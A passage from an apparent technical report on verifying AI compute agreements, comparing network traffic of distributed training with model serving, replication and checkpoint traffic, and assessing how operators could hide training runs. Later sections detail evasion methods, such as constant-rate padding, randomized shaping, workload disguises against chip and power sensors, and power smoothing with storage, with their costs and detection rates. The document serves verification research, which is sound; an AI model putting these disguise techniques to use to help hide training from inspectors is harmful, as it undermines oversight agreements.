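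For pretraining, the most promising cue may be that traffic is nearly equal in both directions. In every version of DiLoCo, a site sends out its copy of some weights and receives a combined copy of the same weights. Traffic stays balanced even when the fragments are small and the timing is loose, as long as both directions use the same number of bits per weight. An inspector could therefore compare hourly totals without seeing separate bursts. The test fails for reinforcement learning, where the two directions carry different kinds of data.

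Pretraining a large model can take weeks, which gives an inspector many steps to average over. But Decoupled DiLoCo also makes long duration a weaker cue. One test run always had four learners and added one to twelve more whenever spare chips were available, to imitate a day-night cycle. A site that joined only at night would leave gaps in the traffic record, although those gaps would form a regular pattern.

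Stable partners are easier to find when sites exchange data directly. If the traffic passes through a syncer, the inspector can look for a few servers that exchange similar amounts with each training site. Cloud storage makes this harder because many unrelated customers use the same service. For Composer 2, the inspector would need the storage company's records to see that one cluster kept writing to a folder and others kept reading from it.

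The total amount of data sent gives a much less precise estimate of the model's size if a developer sends only changed weights. Updates were about 0.8 percent of the full model in Miahi and Belilovsky's live test and 2 percent in Fireworks AI's example, so the same transfer could come from models whose sizes differ by a factor of 2.5.

Repeated transfers of similar size may be more useful for recognizing this traffic than its total volume. Miahi and Belilovsky's uploads stayed close to 108 megabytes throughout training because the share of weights that changed hardly varied. An inspector who could see individual transfers might notice a long series of files of nearly equal size, sent a few minutes apart, with an occasional full copy of the weights if the system sends one.

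## Commercial traffic that resembles training: model serving, storage and replication

Backup software, like distributed training, sends files of similar size at regular intervals. A detector that flagged backups as training would give inspectors too many false alarms, so its designer has to know what lawful traffic looks like. Cloud companies have published measurements of some lawful traffic. These measurements come from working networks between sites, unlike most of the detection tests, but they usually describe a whole network rather than a single link.

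### Inference split between two sites

The large calculated gap between training and inference traffic applies only if text alone crosses the link, which is true when one site handles each request from start to finish. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, proposes splitting long requests between two sites. One site reads the prompt (prefill) and sends the resulting KV cache to the other, which writes the answer (decoding).

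Separating prefill from decoding makes commercial sense because the two stages suit different chips. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic, while decoding mostly needs fast memory, and a company may keep the two kinds of chip in different places. Until recently, the cache was too big to send between those places.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SARA*, give the size of the cache for a conventional model:

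cache size = 2 × tokens × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

The factor of 2 covers the two lists, called keys and values, that each layer keeps for every token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 12,288 numbers per layer, so at 2 bytes per number, a prompt of 2,048 tokens produces about 9.7 gigabytes. This is 4.7 megabytes per token, compared with about 2 bytes for the token as text.

Many newer models use hybrid attention, which shrinks the cache. A few layers still store an entry for every token, but the rest store a record of limited size regardless of prompt length. Moonshot's internal trillion-parameter model produces 200 megabytes of cache for a 1,000-token prompt and 2.4 gigabytes for a 128,000-token prompt, which is 12 times as much data for 128 times as many tokens.

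*Prefill-as-a-Service* calculates the bandwidth in two steps:

KV rate of one group = cache size ÷ time to read the prompt

rate leaving the site = (chips at the site ÷ chips per group) × KV rate of one group

A group of eight Nvidia H200 chips holding one copy of Moonshot's model processes a 32,000-token prompt in 1.84 seconds and produces 735 megabytes of data, a rate of 3.2 gigabits per second. Four such groups, or 32 chips, would send about 13 gigabits per second.

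| Chips reading prompts | Model | Prompt length | Traffic leaving the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Moonshot's internal model, hybrid | 44,000 tokens on average | 13 Gbit/s |
| 512 | Ring-2.5-1T, hybrid | 32,000 tokens | About 170 Gbit/s |
| 512 | Qwen3-235B, conventional attention | 32,000 tokens | 2.1 Tbit/s |
| 512 | MiniMax-M2.5, conventional attention | 32,000 tokens | 3.8 Tbit/s |
| 10,000 | Ring-2.5-1T, hybrid | 128,000 tokens | 1.8 Tbit/s |

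Longer prompts lower the rate because processing time grows faster than cache size. If the 10,000 chips processed 32,000-token prompts instead, they would send about 3.2 terabits per second.

These figures all come from a mathematical model of throughput, not from measurements on a link. The team based the model on timings of real models running on eight-chip servers. The 13-gigabit figure is for 32 H200 chips at one site and 64 H20 chips at another, with about 100 gigabits per second between them. It assumes that requests average 27,000 tokens and that only those above 19,400 tokens, about half of the total, go to the H200s. A different mix of requests would change the result, and so would reusing caches from earlier requests. It's also unclear how many companies split inference between sites this way.

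Even so, the calculation casts doubt on the usual assumption that training moves far more data than inference. A single group of eight chips would generate traffic at 400 times the 1-megabyte-per-second alarm threshold from the two-node laboratory test. The 32-chip case would send three times as much data in one direction as the trillion-parameter training run with H at 100 and 4-bit values, and that run could involve around 200,000 chips.

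Splitting inference can also produce more traffic than conventional synchronization with the same number of chips. With the batch of 130 million tokens assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would take about 200 seconds per training step on a trillion-parameter model. Exchanging gradients at every step would then average 80 gigabits per second each way, less than a twentieth of the 1.8 terabits per second that the same number of chips could send as KV caches. A batch one-tenth as large would raise the training traffic to 800 gigabits per second, still below the KV cache traffic.

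The balance of traffic between directions separates the two much better than volume does. In low-communication pretraining, each site sends about as much as it receives. In the 13-gigabit case, the remote site receives about 1.6 prompts a second, each 44,000 tokens long. At 2 bytes per token, that is about 1.1 megabits per second of text, less than a thousandth of what the site sends. It also receives short acknowledgements of the packets it sends, which would probably outweigh the text but still be a small share of the total.

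This difference could shrink in some deployments. When the link has spare capacity, Moonshot's scheduler can copy stored caches to the site that will use them, possibly toward the prefill site. A company with both kinds of chip at both sites could also have each site read prompts for the other at busy times. Traffic in the two directions might then nearly balance over a whole day.

Burstiness is a weaker cue here because the system is designed to smooth its traffic. The prefill site sends each layer's cache while it computes the next layers, and the scheduler keeps more requests local when the link starts to fill up. On a busy link, an inspector might see a nearly steady stream, much like that of Streaming DiLoCo on a slow link. But this stream should rise and fall with the number of users, while a training run on a fixed set of chips sends about the same amount at 4 a.m. as at noon.

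Stable communication partners don't help distinguish this traffic from training, because the same prefill and decoding clusters would exchange data for as long as the company kept the arrangement. More links may eventually carry this kind of traffic, since Liu and Yu's team also describes prefill in large datacenters with decoding at small sites near users.

### Volumes of storage and replication

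Google's internal copying service, Effingo, shows roughly how much data a large company moves for reasons unrelated to pooled training. *Effingo* (Nawrot and Morton, 2023) explains that Google copies files for the usual reasons of safety and speed, and also to use free storage space and idle computers at other sites. Slashdot's *Need To Move 1.2 Exabytes Across the World Every Day?* (2024), reporting on a Google research paper, gives the average volume as 1.2 exabytes a day. This agrees with the 14 terabytes per second that a Google employee cites in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024).

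A volume of 1.2 exabytes a day is about 111 terabits per second. That is 70 times the rate in each direction for the trillion-parameter training run with an exchange at every step, and about 7,000 times the rate with H at 100. The total covers dozens of clusters on several continents, so any one link carries much less. If 100 links shared it equally, each would average about 1.1 terabits per second, still close to the training run's rate with an exchange at every step.

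Smaller companies also have a lot of data to copy. Patwari, Yadav and Sundaresan, at Uber, describe software that replicates a data store of more than 350 petabytes across regions, partly for disaster recovery. If 1 percent of that store changed every day, copying only the changes would average 324 gigabits per second. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but even 0.1 percent would produce twice as much traffic as the run with H at 100.

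*BDS+* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2021) examines individual transfers in seven days of traffic among more than 30 datacenters run by Baidu, the Chinese search and cloud company. Based on one datacenter chosen at random, it estimates that copying data from one site to several others accounted for 91 percent of traffic between sites.

More than 60 percent of these one-to-many transfers were larger than a terabyte, and 90 percent were larger than 50 gigabytes. A terabyte takes about 27 minutes to send at 5 gigabits per second, so many of the transfers would look like long plateaus in a traffic graph. Ninety percent of the transfers went to at least 60 percent of the datacenters, and the sources and sets of destinations varied widely. Two sites that kept exchanging similar amounts of data only with each other would look quite different.

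The record contains about 1,265 one-to-many transfers. If a detector checked each one once with a 3 percent false alarm rate, the same rate as the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested on chip readings, it would wrongly flag Baidu's traffic as training about 38 times in a week.

#### Copies that travel in both directions

Replication traffic is not always easy to recognize. A backup often moves a file in one direction overall, but the traffic on each link may run both ways.

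Zhang and colleagues give an example in which site A has to copy 3 gigabytes to sites B and C, over links that carry 1 gigabyte per second. Sending the whole file separately to each site takes 3 seconds. If A instead sends one half to B and the other half to C, and B and C exchange halves, the copying takes 2 seconds. The link between B and C then carries 1.5 gigabytes each way at almost the same time, as it might in an all-reduce.

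Companies have a good commercial reason to use such routes, because in a test on 10 of Baidu's datacenters, a system that used them was three to five times as fast as Baidu's existing software. An inspector who watched only the link between B and C could mistake a single copy for synchronization. The resemblance shouldn't last, because the next file will usually have a different size, source and set of destinations. Readings from the links to A would also show where the data came from.

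Effingo also plans its routes across the whole network. Nawrot and Morton explain that if a file in the United States has several destinations in Europe, Effingo sends one copy across the Atlantic and makes the others from it. The same number of bytes then appears on one link after another. Relay servers that distribute new weights during reinforcement learning would produce much the same sequence.

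### Timing, priorities and daily cycles

Much replication can wait, so its timing depends on the network's other traffic. Demand varies widely over the day, leaving capacity idle at night. *Inter-Datacenter Bulk Transfers with NetStitcher* (Laoutaris, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2011) proposed using this idle capacity for backups, large updates and moving data. Effingo's engineers also aim to transfer files when conditions are best instead of at the last moment, according to GIXtools' *Google’s scientists lift lid on Effingo at Sigcomm 2024*.

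In a graph from Baidu, a six-hour bulk transfer that began at 11 p.m. pushed a link's load past the company's safety limit of 80 percent, and delays for urgent traffic grew more than thirtyfold. The previous night, nearly half of the link's bandwidth had gone unused between 4 and 5 a.m. Baidu's newer system predicts urgent traffic and fits bulk transfers into the remaining capacity. This would fill the quiet hours and flatten total traffic, removing one way to tell round-the-clock training from commercial traffic.

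Activity at night is weak evidence of training. Decoupled DiLoCo can add learners when chips become free overnight, but an operator would schedule its backups for the same hours.

Other replication has to happen quickly. Gupta, Iyer and colleagues (2025) describe Fast ACS, a Google system that delivers messages in order and with little delay to up to several thousand recipients in different cities and continents. A rule that flagged prompt, continuous copying as suspicious would also flag systems like Fast ACS.

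Google sorts traffic on B4, its private network between datacenters, into classes by how reliably it must arrive. *B4 and After* (Hong, Mandal and colleagues, 2018) lists availability targets of 99.99 percent for search advertising, 99.9 percent for replication of the advertising database, and 99 percent for copies of the search index, with no target for bulk transfers. Because replication falls into more than one class, an observer can't tell from a packet's priority label whether it belongs to a copy.

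Meta's labels would be even less useful for finding training. Iqbal, Neganov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Express Lane to Efficiency and Reliability* that Meta's backbone has four traffic classes, and that the lowest carries bulk work such as offline AI training and data archiving. They don't say whether the training traffic includes gradients or only data being sent to the chips. Either way, an inspector who picked out that class would still have to separate training traffic from archiving traffic.

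#### How steady urgent traffic is

Wang, Li and colleagues collected 18 days of flow records from all of Baidu's core switches for *Large-Scale Measurements and Prediction of DC-WAN Traffic*. About 38 percent of the traffic between sites was high-priority, meaning it served requests that couldn't wait, and this traffic had a clear daily cycle. Mandal had described Google's traffic between datacenters as lacking a smooth daily rhythm, which makes sense if bulk transfers dominated it.

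This 38 percent is consistent with the finding that one-to-many copying made up 91 percent of Baidu's traffic. One study sorted traffic by urgency and the other by number of destinations, and copying a database can be both urgent and one-to-many. The records may also come from different years.

Baidu's total high-priority traffic changed by an average of 1.1 percent from one five-minute interval to the next, but traffic between individual pairs of sites varied more. The average change was below 3.5 percent for half of the pairs and above 10.5 percent for a tenth of them. The busiest pairs had steadier traffic than the rest.

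These measurements suggest that bursts are harder to find by averaging over many steps than the earlier calculation implied. That calculation assumed random variation of 1 percent of capacity, so a day's averaging would leave the burst nine times as large as the remaining variation. With variation of 3.5 percent, the burst would be less than three times as large. The comparison is rough because Baidu's figures cover five-minute totals and leave out bulk transfers, but a real link could well be noisier than the calculation assumed.

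Stable partners were common at the level of whole sites. A quarter of the site pairs carried 99 percent of the high-priority traffic, and these pairs stayed the same throughout the 18 days. Stable partners are weak evidence of training unless an inspector can see that particular machines keep the same partners.

Traffic at different sites can also rise and fall together without any pooled training. Wang and colleagues found matching trends in the two directions of a link that mostly carried web services, probably because the sites were synchronizing data. Two other pairs of sites, with no direct connection to each other, also had similar trends because both mostly carried AI services. A surge in user requests can affect many sites at once, so an inspector comparing traffic at two sites would have to look for matching training steps and ignore slower changes in demand.

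AI traffic was among the steadiest kinds in the study, but web search and database traffic were about as steady, so steadiness can't identify training. Baidu's AI category covers distributed machine learning, but the records don't show how much of it was training.

The study could identify these services only because Baidu keeps a directory that matches addresses and port numbers to services. A tunnel would hide those addresses and port numbers from an outside inspector. The study sampled one packet in 1,024, which was enough to estimate large flows.

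#### Measurements that go out of date

Commercial traffic grows too fast for an inspector to rely on an old baseline. Traffic on B4 grew a hundredfold in five years, doubling about every nine months. Converge Digest's *Meta's Networking @Scale* (2024) reports that AI traffic on Meta's backbone had more than doubled each year since 2022 and that demand was volatile. A detector that treated an unexpected doubling as a new training run would soon flag ordinary growth.

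Replication, the need for fresh data and inference across regions helped increase Meta's traffic by 30 to 50 percent, according to @Scale's *AI Impact on Backbone*, the summary of a talk by Meta. The company's engineers had expected most AI traffic to stay inside datacenters. Meta responded partly by scheduling bulk transfers and placing work closer to the data it uses. Both changes would alter the traffic patterns that a detector had learned.

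Measurements from a general backbone may also be a poor guide to links built for AI. Meta says that its AI network between a single pair of sites is twice the size of the global backbone it spent ten years building. This comparison is of capacity, not traffic, and Meta hasn't published a breakdown of what those links carry. If pooled training fills most of such a link, replication traffic will mask it less well than on an older backbone.

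An inspector would also have to monitor all the parallel routes between two sites. Meta's main backbone consists of eight separate networks, and software divides traffic among them according to available capacity. Iqbal and colleagues describe a case where maintenance removed a quarter of one network's capacity at a site, and the software moved some of its traffic to the other seven. A tap on only that network would have recorded a drop even if the sites were exchanging as much data as before. This could spoil a test that looks for the same number of bytes at every training step.

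Ordinary computing can keep a link busy for days, so sustained heavy traffic doesn't indicate training either. Bazzaz, Bi and colleagues found in *Preventing Network Bottlenecks* that 13 percent of overloads on the links above Google's server racks lasted between one day and two weeks, and that storage was a major cause. They measured links inside datacenters and left out machine-learning clusters, so the percentage may not apply to links between sites.

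### Finished models and checkpoints

A company that serves a model from many sites has to send the model's weights to each of them. Published measurements rarely separate these transfers from other file transfers, but the size of the model gives a good estimate of how much data each site receives. At 16 gigabits per second, the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model take about 17 minutes to send. The data goes one way, and every site receives the same amount.

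Sending a new commercial model to the servers that will run it is easy to distinguish from gradient exchange, which continues in both directions throughout a training run. It is much harder to distinguish from sending out a full set of weights during reinforcement learning, because the files can be identical in size and format. The main difference is how often new weights are sent. INTELLECT-2 produced new weights about every 22 minutes in one experiment, while a company might release a new commercial model every few weeks.

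Some commercial services could update their models much more often. Suppose a company retrains a trillion-parameter recommendation model at one site and sends the full weights to other sites every hour to keep up with new data. Each receiving site would download an average of 4.4 gigabits per second. That is about the same rate as low-communication training with H at 100 and 4-bit values, although all the traffic goes in one direction.

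Return traffic might not distinguish reinforcement learning from model serving. A site that generates rollouts sends back text and perhaps some extra numbers, while a site that serves users may send back request logs. Hong and colleagues list logs among the ordinary traffic on Google's network. If a company uses customer logs to improve its next model, the traffic may look like that of reinforcement learning with very infrequent updates.

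Checkpoint traffic is a closer match for low-communication training. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, including the optimizer state, could be about 6 terabytes. An operator who trained the model at one site and copied a checkpoint to another site every hour would send 13 gigabits per second on average, close to the 16 gigabits per second for pooled training with H at 100.

The timing could match as well. Training software often saves a checkpoint after a set number of steps, so the interval between copies would vary with the length of the training steps, as the interval between DiLoCo exchanges does. An inspector would see a large transfer of constant size, repeated for weeks, that came from a real training run. The clearest sign that the run isn't pooled is the absence of a comparable transfer in the other direction.

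That sign disappears if each site trains its own trillion-parameter model and stores its checkpoints at the other. The link then carries equal amounts in both directions, between the same partners, for weeks. Unless the two jobs run in step, their transfers should drift out of sync, whereas the exchanges in synchronous DiLoCo stay together. But backups scheduled on the hour would also stay together, and Decoupled DiLoCo has looser timing, so the inspector might need records from the chips or storage servers to tell these cases apart.

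It is hard to say how common such backups are. Iqbal and colleagues list checkpointing among the causes of rapid growth on Meta's backbone but don't give its volume.

### Which kinds of traffic an inspector could confuse

In the table, M marks something an operator or researcher measured or directly observed in a system that joined separate sites. I marks an inference from calculations, a system's design or measurements inside a cluster. The trillion-parameter rows again assume 10-second steps and 16-bit values unless stated otherwise.

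| Traffic | Volume | Timing | Direction | Stability of partners | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional synchronization | 1.6 Tbit/s each way for a trillion parameters (I) | Usually a burst at every step (I) | Equal both ways (I) | Same machines throughout (I) | Weeks for a large model (I) |
| Low-communication training | 4 to 16 Gbit/s each way for a trillion parameters, H of 100 and 4- or 16-bit values (I) | Bursts minutes apart, or a nearly steady stream (I) | Equal both ways (I) | Same sites, sometimes through intermediate servers (I) | Weeks, possibly with gaps (I) |
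| Weight pushes in reinforcement learning | 108 MB to 62 GB per update in two runs (M) | About every 22 minutes in one run (M) | Weights one way, rollouts the other (M) | One trainer and many rollout machines, often through storage or relays (M) | As long as the run lasts (I) |
| KV cache transfer | 13 Gbit/s from 32 chips, 1.8 Tbit/s from 10,000 (I) | Smoothed, but follows user demand (I) | Mostly from the prefill site (I) | Same two clusters (I) | As long as the service runs (I) |
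| Storage replication | Over 1 TB for most of Baidu's one-to-many transfers (M) | Can be fitted around urgent traffic (M) | One source to many sites, though links may carry data both ways (M) | Changes from one transfer to the next (M) | Six hours for one large transfer (M) |
| Model distribution | 2 TB per site for a trillion parameters (I) | At each release or update (I) | One way (I) | One source and the serving sites (I) | Minutes to hours per release (I) |

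An inspector can easily tell conventional synchronization from model distribution, which doesn't repeat at every step or produce an equal flow in return. With enough time to watch, the inspector can also tell it from most storage replication, because successive files vary in size and destination. Total volume doesn't distinguish synchronization from storage or KV-cache traffic. But if one site does nearly all the prefill, KV-cache traffic flows mostly one way, which should be enough to tell it from synchronization.

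Low-communication training and KV cache transfer can have the same volume, smoothness and partners, so the direction of traffic becomes even more important for telling them apart. If both sites do prefill for each other, the inspector would have to rely on the daily cycle of user demand, which may be missing from commercial services that run scheduled work around the clock. Low-communication training is hardest to distinguish from checkpoint exchange between two sites, since the two could match in every column of the table.

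Weight updates that contain only the changes are unusually small for replication between large sites. Fireworks AI's average of about 22 gigabytes would fall among the smallest tenth of Baidu's one-to-many transfers. But that comparison leaves out the many smaller files that cloud customers store and retrieve. Updates that pass through a commercial storage service could be hard to distinguish from those files.

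Full weight pushes in reinforcement learning and commercial model distribution are the most alike, because a single transfer can contain the same bytes in both cases. An inspector could infer reinforcement learning if a new version went out every 20 minutes and text steadily returned to the training site. But if a new version went out only once a day, the traffic could just as easily come from a commercial service updating its model and collecting its logs.

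## Detection when the operator disguises its traffic

The traffic patterns described so far come from operators who sent data in whatever way suited the work. An operator that wants to disguise its traffic controls the equipment at both ends of the link, so it can change when packets leave, how large they are and how many carry real data. Nobody appears to have published a test of training detection on a real datacenter link against such an operator. The nearest evidence comes from research on traffic privacy, and from tests in which researchers disguised training that was monitored by sensors on chips and power lines.

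Privacy researchers usually look for ways to stop an eavesdropper who has tapped an honest company's links from learning anything useful. Under an AI agreement, the inspector is in the eavesdropper's position, so an operator could use the same defenses to disguise its traffic.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) sorts the defenses used in Tor, an anonymous browsing network, into two classes. Obfuscation adds dummy packets and alters bursts to obscure traffic patterns, while regularization makes traffic fit a standard pattern.

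Blurring traffic patterns is risky because classifiers keep improving, and an inspector who kept recordings of a link could run a better classifier on them years later. For *NetShaper* (2023), Sabzi, Vora and colleagues streamed 100 videos between Oregon and Montreal, 100 times each, and recorded only how much data crossed in each second. Their new classifier identified the video more than 99 percent of the time, despite the noise that the internet added to every recording. An older classifier was right 1 percent of the time.

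### Sending at a constant rate

An operator can disguise its traffic by making it look the same whatever it carries. *ditto* (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022) describes a system that does this on 100-gigabit links between an organization's sites. A switch at each end sends packets at a fixed rate in a repeating sequence of sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. It pads each real packet up to one of these sizes, holds it until that size comes up in the sequence, and sends a dummy packet when no real one is waiting. Encryption makes real and dummy packets look alike, and the switch at the far end removes the padding.

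The operator fixes the sequence in advance, so the visible traffic is independent of the real traffic. If the equipment works correctly, an observer learns nothing from packet sizes, timing or volume, however long they record. Meier and colleagues also tested a neural network that identifies websites from encrypted traffic. It worked on the unprotected link, but with padding on, it did no better than guessing among two to nine sites.

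Sending traffic at a constant rate over a datacenter link would remove most of the cues discussed so far. There would be no repeating volume and no rhythm to find by averaging over many steps. If both directions ran at the same constant rate, an observer would also lose the balance between directions, which is the best clue for separating low-communication training from KV-cache traffic.

The performance loss from disguising traffic depends on how much of the link the operator needs for real data. Meier and colleagues' system carried up to about 60 gigabits per second almost without loss when packet sizes were taken from internet traffic, and about 90 when all packets were the same size. Bulk transfers such as gradients mostly use full-size packets, so they should come close to the higher figure. APNIC's *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs* (2022), an article by the developers,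 adds that heavier loads hurt performance but don't expose the traffic.

Dummy packets cost little on fiber that the operator already owns or leases at a fixed price, but the switches that add them cost more. Meier and colleagues estimate that one 64-port switch can protect about 20 links, so padding the 16 petabits per second that Meta has between a pair of AI regions would take about 8,000 such switches at each end. A pooled training run needs only a small fraction of that capacity, which would be cheap to pad.

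The MACsec padding amendment, IEEE's *802.1AEdk* (2023), lets the sender choose frame sizes and sending times. According to IEEE draft text, protecting only some traffic, or varying the settings, can reveal changes in the underlying traffic. An operator who turned on padding when a training run began would cause a visible change in the traffic at that time. Constant settings avoid this but can degrade quality of service more.

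Padding alone is weak evidence that an operator is hiding training, because it is a standard privacy measure. For example, *MAC Privacy Linux*, from the US national laboratory PNNL, implements the IEEE's MAC privacy amendment on Linux machines.

Low-communication training, the traffic an inspector most wants to recognize, is among the easiest to hide by sending at a constant rate, because its exchanges are predictable and not urgent. Streaming DiLoCo already spreads them out, so the trillion-parameter run with H at 100 could send a steady 16 gigabits per second with almost no dummy data. Constant-rate sending is most wasteful for urgent, unpredictable bursts, because the operator has to reserve capacity for the largest burst or make users wait.

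### Sending at a randomized rate

Sabzi and colleagues designed NetShaper to avoid wasting bandwidth by sending at a constant rate. It holds outgoing data in a queue and, at fixed intervals, adds a random number to the queue's length in bytes and sends that many bytes. If the random number is positive, dummy data makes up the difference, and if it is negative, some real data waits for a later interval.

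This gives a guarantee called differential privacy. For any two sufficiently similar streams of traffic, A and B, and any pattern an observer might see:

P(pattern given A) ≤ e^ε × P(pattern given B) + δ

A small ε means the observer can hardly tell the streams apart, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails. Unlike the guarantee from sending at a constant rate, this one weakens the longer the observer watches. In Sabzi and colleagues' example, ε is 1 after five seconds, 8.9 after a five-minute video and 38.8 after an hour. At 38.8, the multiplier e^ε is a 17-digit number. The guarantee is therefore practically meaningless after an hour, and a large pretraining run can last for weeks.

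Much weaker settings still defeated the classifiers in practice. With 40 videos, the better classifier failed at ε up to about 1,000, although Sabzi and colleagues say that even 200 is too large to mean much in theory. That result may not carry over to training, because each recording covered only five minutes of a video, while an inspector could average over thousands of similar training steps. NetShaper also aims to hide the content of traffic, such as which video someone is watching, but not the type of traffic, which an operator would need to hide here.

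Hiding a large, steady stream with random noise also takes a lot of bandwidth. In the video example, streams differ by up to 2.5 megabytes, and keeping ε at 1 over four intervals requires noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes in each interval, about seven times the difference. A training stream of 16 gigabits per second adds 10 gigabytes in five seconds. Hiding its presence to the same standard would require noise of about 72 gigabytes in every one-second interval, or 576 gigabits per second. Sending at a constant rate could hide the same stream with little more than the 16 gigabits per second the stream already uses.

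The delay would matter more to other users of the link than to training. Small web responses averaged 30 milliseconds when NetShaper sent data every 10 milliseconds, and 77 milliseconds when it sent data every 100 milliseconds. Even data-parallel training tolerates longer delays than these.

### What padding leaves visible

The visible rate on a padded link is still an upper limit on the rate of real data, so an inspector can use it to calculate the largest model the link could synchronize. For a link padded to a constant 100 gigabits per second, with 10-second steps, 100 steps between synchronizations (H = 100) and 4-bit values, the maximum is 25 trillion parameters, which rules out very little. Padding also prevents low readings, which would be the most informative, so an honest operator who pads a nearly idle link can't use its traffic to show how little real data it carries.

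When an operator disguises the traffic on a link made of many channels, an inspector might still see how many channels are switched on. Similarly, *Classification of Encrypted IoT Traffic Despite Padding and Shaping* (2021) points out that when internet-connected devices all send at one constant rate, an outside observer might still infer how many are active.

An inspector can learn much more from flow records and byte counters collected before traffic reaches the padding equipment than from the padded link. *TARANET* (2018), a design for anonymous communication, explains that a machine that pads a link can tell real packets from dummy ones, so anyone who controls the machine can still analyze the traffic. If the computers at the ends of the connection create the dummy packets instead, the machines in between can't tell the difference, and those records would count dummy data as real.

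An inspector with computers at both sites could also send test traffic across a padded link and estimate the real load from its delays and losses, as Meier and colleagues acknowledge. The estimate would be rough, and an operator who recognized the test traffic could give it priority.

### Disguised training seen from the chips

Even if an operator pads the traffic on a link, the chips at either end still have to compute gradients and update weights. Rahman and Tajdari tested their GPU classifier against disguised training over five rounds, each time writing new disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. The 20 resulting families of disguise included reduced use of the chip, imitation of other workloads, and training mixed with inference. Of their 867 training runs, 421 were disguised.

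A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads caught some disguises less than 10 percent of the time, but once it was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A test that withheld a whole family of disguises from the training data is more useful to an inspector, because a real operator might invent something new. Detection in that test averaged 95.2 percent, excluding the families from the last round.

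When the evader could study how the classifier worked, up to 94 percent of the disguised training escaped detection at first. After being retrained on the other disguises, the classifier caught 87 percent of one new family of disguises and 43 percent of another, which used LoRA and mixed the training with a lot of inference.

The detection rate was at least 99.6 percent when the disguised training used several GPUs. This is encouraging because a large run needs thousands of GPUs, but no test used more than eight GPUs or more than one machine.

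Gargiulo and Kulp used their external current probe to test four disguises on 17 language models, all running on one Nvidia H200. They made ten five-second recordings of each combination. When they left one disguise out of the classifier's training data, the classifier still detected at least 99 percent of the recordings of that disguise in three of the four cases. It again did worse on LoRA mixed with inference, detecting 48 to 88 percent.

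Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during a weight update raised that figure to at least 98 percent. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it never relabeled their recordings of inference or non-AI work. Because they added the rule to counter this particular disguise, the result is weaker evidence of how well detection would work against other disguises. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

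### Disguised training seen from the power supply

An inspector may find it easier to install one power meter for a whole site than a probe on every chip. During training, chips draw more power while computing and less while exchanging gradients, so the site's power use rises and falls with each step. Kimpson and colleagues simulated site-level metering where the site claims to be running inference and the operator knows exactly how the detector works.

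A simple test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 percent when the rate wandered by about a tenth of a step per second. Kimpson and colleagues' tracker instead divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a strong frequency that changes slowly from one piece to the next:

score = (strength along the path − penalty for jumps) ÷ number of pieces

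The team tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings, and the tracker detected at least 95 percent of the runs at 43 of those settings. Inserting idle time hid at most 24 percent and made training take more than two and a half times as long. Varying the amount of work in each step was more effective, and one version hid 73 percent of five-minute recordings without slowing the chips. In a test on a 30-million-parameter model, however, that version needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

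With the false alarm rate set at 0.1 percent per run, the tracker detected 44 percent of runs with that disguise within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Longer monitoring would not have detected most of the remaining runs, because their scores were too close to those of inference.

| Signal | Setting | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry, Rahman and Tajdari | Real runs on up to 8 GPUs | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% caught | Left for later work |
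| Electrical current, Gargiulo and Kulp | Real runs on one GPU | 97% accuracy on unseen models | 48% to 88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule | 28% to 69% of training speed across four disguises |
| Site power, Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated datacenter | At least 96% caught in five minutes | 27% caught in five minutes, 87% in a day | 93% more computing |

The tests used different workloads, disguises and lengths of observation, so these percentages shouldn't be read as a ranking. The site-power figures need the most caution because they come from simulated training and inference. The tracker searched only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. A run with the 10-second steps assumed in the earlier examples would fall outside that range, and finding it would require analyzing longer pieces of the recording.

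Energy storage between the meter and the chips could also hide training by smoothing the site's power use, and a site might install it simply to protect the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

### Combining the signals

Chip and power readings alone can't show whether two sites are training the same model, and padding the link between them hides the traffic bursts that might. If the sites exchange gradients at every step, a slow chip at one site would hold up both, so an inspector with synchronized power meters might be able to connect them by looking for slowdowns that appear at both sites together.

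Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would work less well for low-communication training, in which the sites rarely or never wait for each other. The chips within each site should still synchronize at every step, so a power meter could detect that a site was training, but not whether it was training jointly with other sites.

There is some evidence that different sensors catch different mistakes in a disguise. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket and compared the readings with the GPU's own. The difference was 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts for four kinds of disguise that kept the CPU busy. The wall meter picked up this extra CPU activity, but the GPU's measurements did not.

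When an inspector can't trust a chip's own readings, timing its answers to test calculations could help. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a GPU calculations that should take a known time. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else, though the paper presents this as an indication of use rather than proof. A late answer wouldn't by itself distinguish training from inference, but it could help to check a claim that a group of chips is idle.

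All these methods require the inspector to know where the sites are. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looks for undeclared sites in electricity records. Sixteen H100 GPUs and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use power that steadily, and of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly flat load.

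A small group of chips behind the meter of a large factory is much harder to find. Parshall concludes that inspectors would have to visit possible hosts, in many scenarios making about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as US workplace-safety inspectors make. Hiding 20,000 GPUs would be harder because they would draw 32 megawatts, and only about fifty US industrial sites are large enough to conceal them. The study leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

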